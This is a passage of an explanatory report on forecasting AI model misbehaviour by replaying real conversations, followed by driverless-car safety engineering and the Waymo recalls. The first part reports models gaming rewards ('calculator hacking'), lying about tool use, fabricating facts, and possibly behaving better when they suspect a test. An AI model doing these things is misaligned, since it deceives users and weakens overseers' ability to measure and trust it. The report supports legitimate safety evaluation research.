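| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

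The replays predicted the rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though that rate had more than tripled. Their forecast for fabricated facts was poor, and this weighed heavily on their score because fabricated facts are common. When a forecast underestimates a rate by half, the penalty is about 100 times as large for a behaviour that is 100 times as common. Without fabricated facts, the replays would have had a better average score than the old rates. The test had too few common categories to show which method is better in general.

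The results also changed as the team revised the forecasts and corrected errors.

| Version of the analysis | Replays better than old rates? | Replays better than difficult prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, before the team saw outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

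One correction fixed the calculation for the difficult prompts, which made them a stronger baseline. The other fixed a GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts that had been miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that made the old rates look worse than they were. Williams and colleagues made both corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final result against difficult prompts as confirmation, although its p-value is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

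### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. It is a form of reward hacking, where a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers intended.

When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated search found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. This is limited evidence that the search would find other behaviours, because calculator hacking was fairly common and is the only significant new misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. A search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, and the team concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. That conclusion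 assumes that the search catches any kind that appears at least ten times.

Finding the behaviour was easier than predicting its rate in a later model. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have given a figure too low by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far developers can rely on the method.

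### Why the largest errors occurred

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently (a distribution shift) or because the replay environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release.

Suppose that GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, in 25 when replayed on its own conversations, and in 50 in real use. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 25/20, or 1.25. The change in environment accounts for a factor of 50/25, or 2, because the model and the conversations are the same in both cases. Together they make the real rate 2.5 times the forecast. The two errors can also partly cancel, if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

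Flaws in the replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their replays used different software from ChatGPT's to generate replies. They have since corrected this mismatch.

This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay environment but can't control how people will use a new model. They can also measure the environment's accuracy before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. That check may miss problems that affect only the new model, for instance if it uses a tool in a way the current one never did.

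Changes in the conversations had only a small effect, but the effect may be larger if the product changes more. All four models were successive versions used in the same chat service, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even within one model's deployment, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than they typically did between one model and the next. This suggests that it is better to replay the most recent conversations, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation.

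### Models that recognise a test

Forecasts can also be wrong because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If it is more careful during tests, its measured failure rate will be too low.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in real use, in replays and in traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people might grade or oversee it.

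| Sign of a test | Real use | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is being evaluated | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76.0% |

Traditional tests often had a recognizable format, such as an exam-style question. The replays used real messages, so they contained few such clues. The similar rates make test recognition an unlikely cause of large errors in the forecasts, though they do not prove that GPT-5.2 behaved identically in both settings.

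Coding agents are harder to replay because they can make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. If an unreleased agent used the real tools, it could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

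They developed this approach on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge model compared each simulated run with the real one and tried to tell which was real. The simulated run fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, about the rate expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a drop of 53%. But in 9.6% of runs, Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

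Astra may therefore have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had said it suspected this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes suspicion a less likely explanation, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also notes that the 0.76% is not a clean comparison, because several different models produced the original traffic. It adds that metagaming was almost equally common in real and simulated runs.

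Some signs of a test may be impossible to remove because they also occur in real work. According to a reply under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, both in simulation and in real use.

### Replays with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons,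 compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat, at a rate similar to that in real use. The conversations were older than the behaviour, so a replay can reveal a failure that never occurred in the original. WildChat worked much less well for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as misrepresenting completed work, with errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

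Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which helps graders recognise deception. Without this reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to identify any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. They caution that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The agreement may also mean that both methods mostly measure common faults rather than the rare, dangerous ones that Petri was designed to find.

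### Failures that replays are likely to miss

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Importance sampling or extreme-value forecasts could extend the method to rarer failures, but neither would help much with failures that depend on something the old conversations never required. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work on tasks for long periods failed during internal use in ways that existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. Regenerating one reply in an ordinary chat would probably not reveal problems that develop over a long task.

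### Later use and criticism

OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), comparing replays of the new model with replays of the old one instead of with real use. If the environment halves a misbehaviour's rate in both sets of replays, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI also checked the environment by comparing GPT-5.5's replays with its real conversations, which differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

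OpenAI forecast in the card that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 when used for coding within the company. It saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, because it had changed the replay system too much since making them. The blogger thezvi complained more broadly in *GPT-5.6* that changes in method had made many of the card's measurements incompatible with those in earlier cards.

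Press coverage has been more favourable than the full results justify. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% success rate but not that the method did no better than assuming rates would stay the same. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Other AI companies could attempt one with their own conversations, but outsiders can check forecasts for ChatGPT only if OpenAI publishes the actual rates.

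## Designing systems for failures nobody predicted

Engineers who build aircraft, power stations and cars also have to allow for failures that no test or replay has revealed. They try to limit the harm by restricting where a system operates, adding independent checks, and changing its design as they learn from its use. The recent recalls at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, are a good test of these ideas on public roads.

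### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

A car can cause a crash even when none of its parts is broken. Its camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a grey car from a grey road. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, in 2022 to deal with hazards of this kind. A companion standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor.

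ISO 21448 traces hazardous behaviour to a weakness in the system, called a "functional insufficiency", and a "triggering condition", the feature of the situation that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. The weakness may lie in what the system can do or in how its designers specified it. For example, a camera whose image turns white in very bright light has a functional insufficiency, and low sun straight ahead is a triggering condition for it.

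The standard sorts situations into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Ordinary traffic that the car handles well | Low sun, which engineers know can blind the camera |
| Unknown | An odd vehicle that nobody tested but the car handles well | A situation that nobody considered and in which the car fails |

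The two hazardous areas together correspond to the failure region. Engineers shrink the known area by improving the design or restricting the system's use. They shrink the unknown area mainly by discovering hazardous situations, for example through long drives on public roads or randomly generated simulations. Each discovery moves a situation into the known area, where engineers can deal with it. Before release, the developer has to argue that the remaining risk from both areas is acceptably low, and after release it has to keep looking for unknown hazards.

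Nobody can list the unknown hazards, but a formula from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, gives a rough idea of how often a fleet will meet one:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events seen)

Suppose engineers record 200 hazardous events in a million miles, sort them by triggering condition, and find 12 conditions that occurred only once. About 6% of future events should then have a new triggering condition, or about 12 events in the next million miles. The estimate assumes that engineers notice the events and sort them correctly, and that the cars keep driving in the same mix of conditions. It would not hold if the cars expanded to a snowy city.

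### Operational design domains

An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which a system is permitted to operate, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Narrowing the ODD can lower the failure rate without changing the model, because the system receives fewer of the inputs on which it fails.

The restriction works only if the system stays within it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the perception system must therefore also determine whether the car is in a permitted domain. A satellite receiver and a clock can establish the place and time. Recognising a flood or roadworks is much harder, and usually relies on the same cameras and networks as the driving. If a network misclassifies a flooded road as merely wet, the car detects neither the hazard nor that it has left its ODD.

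A car that correctly recognises that it has left its ODD still has to do something safe. Stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than continuing slowly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and kept going.

Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. It later recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles, and was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

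The restriction does not depend on a car's cameras recognising deep water, so it should still work when they fail to. But it also keeps cars off some roads that turn out to be dry, and it covers only a hazard that Waymo already knew about.

### Guards that engineers can understand

Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London and John Rushby of the research institute SRI take what they call a dependability perspective, which requires engineers to understand the behaviour of safety-critical components almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned models, so they want designers to trust the models as little as possible and surround them with simpler "guards" that check the system's behaviour during operation and intervene when necessary.

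A component is assured when its developers can justify strong confidence in it with evidence and explicit arguments. They must show that the requirements would keep the system safe in its environment, that the specification meets those requirements, that the program matches the specification, and that any other code in the program does no unacceptable harm. A learned model usually has no specification to compare it with.

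How reliable the guard has to be depends on how often the system needs it. Each such occasion is a demand:

rate of catastrophic failures = rate of demands × chance that the guard fails on a demand

Suppose a learned model steers into danger once in 1,000 hours, and the system must meet the airliner target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The guard may then fail at most once in every million times it is needed. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 million realistic emergencies without a failure.

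Understanding a system can greatly reduce the testing it needs. If developers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance that it will run for another *n* at about 50%. But if analysis has made the developers 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, they can use *n* hours without a failure to predict about 10*n* more.

The developers can also build confidence in stages. In the first year there are few copies of a new system, so they might need confidence for only 100,000 hours of use, which would take 10,000 hours of testing. They can then use each year's experience to support a prediction for the larger fleet in the next year. This reasoning depends on their initial 95% confidence that the system has no faults. Developers who cannot tell which rule a network has learned have no comparable basis for that confidence.

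Guards work well when the safety rule is simple. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and override the learned controller at the boundary. Designers don't need to predict how the controller will fail. They can sometimes change the product to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own track doesn't need learned perception to deal with other traffic.

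### The difficulty of guarding perception

A car on an ordinary road has no such simple boundary. Its perception system builds a world model, which describes the nearby vehicles, people, lanes and signs, and its action system uses the world model to plan a path. A guard written as conventional software can check whether the path would hit anything in the world model, but if a pedestrian is missing from the world model, the guard will approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

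A world model can include an object and still be wrong about it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next 4.4 seconds, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and because of these changes it never established where she was heading.

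Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways to combine learned and conventional parts:

| Design | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and actions without a guard | No |
| A guard that checks actions against the same world model | No, because errors in perception also mislead the guard |
| A guard with its own learned perception | No, because the guard's world model may be the wrong one |
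| Two different perception systems that contribute to one world model, with a guard on actions | Weakly |
| A conventional backup, such as automatic emergency braking | Yes, for the hazards the backup can detect |

The rating for two perception systems is only "weakly" because nobody can feasibly show that their errors are independent.

The conventional backup is easier to assure, but it is crude. In tests by the American Automobile Association, emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Frequent hard braking would also annoy passengers and could cause crashes behind the car.

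For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layering systems as nuclear power stations do. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a highly assured system can shut it down. In a car, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A learned safety system that detected only that something was in the way could change lanes early. If the safety system did nothing, the conventional backup would brake hard.

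Engineers don't have to assure the learned safety system, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare. If it reduced demands on the backup from one per 1,000 hours to one per 10,000, a backup that failed once in 100,000 demands would meet the target in the earlier example. This holds only if the remaining demands are no harder for the backup than the ones the safety system removed. They may well be harder, since an object that two learned systems handle badly could also be difficult for a simple sensor.

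Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several backups, each suited to a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic. On an open highway, cameras with conventional software could look further ahead and slow the car. An assured detector would choose between the backups, so the system would still have to recognise an ODD, but this should be less difficult because telling a traffic jam from an open highway is easier than judging the depth of a flood.

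Even a perfect collision guard covers only collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco. Developers can't write a guard for a kind of harm they haven't thought of, so they also need a way to discover new kinds from experience.

### Near misses and continual redesign

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, set out an approach to this problem in a talk, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025). For known hazards, Dietterich would keep the traditional process but change how developers train the model. Instead of gathering whatever data are available, they would divide the ODD into scenarios and deliberately collect examples of each. They would also check that the model does nothing strange between neighbouring training examples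 *x₁* and *x₂*, by finding the largest value of

| *f*(α*x₁* + (1 − α)*x₂*) − [α*f*(*x₁*) + (1 − α)*f*(*x₂*)] |, for α between 0 and 1

This is the distance between the model's output and a straight line drawn between its outputs at the two examples. If those outputs are 1.0 and 1.2, the line's midpoint is 1.1. If the model gives 3.0 halfway between the examples, the distance there is 1.9, and the developers should collect more data. Dietterich notes that existing methods for this calculation may not scale up. The check also doesn't cover inputs that lie outside the training examples, such as flooded roads when all the examples are of dry roads.

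For unknown hazards, Dietterich adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view of safety as a control problem. The controllers are the people who build, operate, maintain and regulate the system, and they must keep it safe despite disturbances such as budget cuts and new situations on the road. Dietterich proposes that they track the number of anomalies and near misses, because both can reveal a new kind of failure before it causes harm. He considers AI methods for detecting anomalies mature, although none is guaranteed to detect everything new.

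Some near misses are easy to record. If a car should stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, its software can log every time it comes closer. But suppose a pedestrian jumps back 2 metres and the car passes 2.5 metres away. The log shows a safe distance, although the gap would have been only half a metre without the jump. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss. The theory of causality developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl provides a formal basis for calculating what would have happened in such cases, but Dietterich thinks AI still needs practical methods for detecting these near misses.

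Finding a new hazard is useful only if someone can change the design. Dietterich argues that engineers tend to optimise a system for cost and weight as well as for the hazards they know, which can leave it vulnerable to hazards they don't know. So he wants them to keep the design process "on standby", with the alternatives they considered still available, so they can revise earlier decisions quickly.

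### Whether a warning comes before serious harm

Learning from near misses requires that the early failures are survivable and that someone notices them. Write *c* for the chance that a failure causes serious harm, and *d* for the chance that the developers notice a failure that does not. If these stay constant and the failures are independent, the chance of a warning before the first serious harm is

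(1 − *c*)*d* / [(1 − *c*)*d* + *c*]

| Failures that cause serious harm | Harmless failures that developers notice | Chance that a warning comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 97% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 23% |

Supporters of near-miss learning can reply that designers influence both how harmful failures are and how many are noticed. Driving slowly at first makes failures less harmful. A guard turns some crashes into emergency stops and records each stop. Police and public reports can reveal failures that the company's monitoring misses, and counterfactual analysis can find those missing from its distance logs.

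These replies are persuasive for cars, where many mistakes hurt nobody, but much less so when a single failure could be catastrophic, because developers would then have to prevent the first one. Dietterich also points out that general-purpose AI could cause a very wide range of harms, usually has no defined ODD, and lacks well-developed institutions for keeping it safe after release.

A warning also has to lead to a redesign that works. The redesign may fail because the near miss had a different cause from the later crash, or because the developers misunderstood what caused the near miss, as people often do when they try to explain a group of errors.

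### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that made them avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led a car yielding to a school bus to treat itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on while children might still be crossing.

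The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so testing it alone might have revealed nothing. The cars had also recognised the buses. A collision guard would not have intervened unless someone stepped into the road.

Waymo knows of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile test of the new software would have had about a 40% chance of producing no citations. Illegal passes were presumably more frequent than citations, because the police do not see every one.

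Waymo's monitoring detected the earliest known case, from 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. Waymo sent a software fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

Schools in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at times when pupils commonly get on and off buses. Tanya Topka, an NHTSA official, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so. Such a restriction would have depended only on the time and date, whereas the software fix relied on the cars responding correctly to each bus.

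The incidents continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining cases in Austin from 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

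The fix may still have had some effect, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it. Then 60% came afterwards, even though the weekly rate fell by about 73%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not published the total, so the actual rates are unknown. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the fix was inadequate, but the later incidents show that cars continued to pass stopped buses.

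### The freeway recalls

Waymo has also had to correct its cars' behaviour around closed freeway lanes more than once. The events up to June in this table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later ones come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
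|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
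| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall over closed lanes and another over manual traffic control |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said the cars involved in the incidents may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. These causes call for different repairs, since better recognition would not help a car that steers between cones to avoid something else. Waymo's June update addressed both and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction Zones* quotes a Waymo statement that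 described the problem as "an area of improvement".

The day after the incidents on 9 November, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. The November recall over closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. Waymo had already fixed the problem behind the other recall, which was that cars did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

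Waymo describes both recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands into more complex driving. It says that no collisions or injuries resulted from the closed-lane incidents in October and November. This supports part of Dietterich's case, since the company had many warnings before anyone was hurt. But Waymo responded with several changes, and its cars still entered closed lanes, once within three days of an update. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the changes failed to fully correct the original causes or the later incidents had new ones.

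Removing freeways from the ODD is a more dependable remedy, because a car can avoid them using its map and does not need to recognise cones. It protects road crews even if nobody understands why the cars entered the closed lanes. But it takes away the freeway trips that the cars would have completed safely.

### A low crash rate alongside new kinds of failure

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on average. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. According to Rivers, Waymo now puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. The peer-reviewed data predate every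 incident in these recalls, as well as Waymo's first freeway trips for the public.

More recent crash data might look much the same, because crash counts leave out cars that drive through a closed lane without hitting anything. Suppose driverless cars have 0.5 serious crashes per 10 million miles and human drivers have 5. If the driverless cars start to enter closed lanes twice per 10 million miles, and one entry in 100 causes a serious crash, their rate rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. They are still about 90% safer than human drivers on average, but nearly all of the added risk falls on road crews.

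A large average improvement may not be enough for the public either. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be "nowhere near good enough". Germany had about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Diess believed that 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that driverless cars may need to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. If human drivers have 5 serious crashes per 10 million miles, a car 100 times safer could have a total of only 0.05. A failure in closed lanes that adds 0.02 would no longer be negligible, because it would account for 40% of that total.
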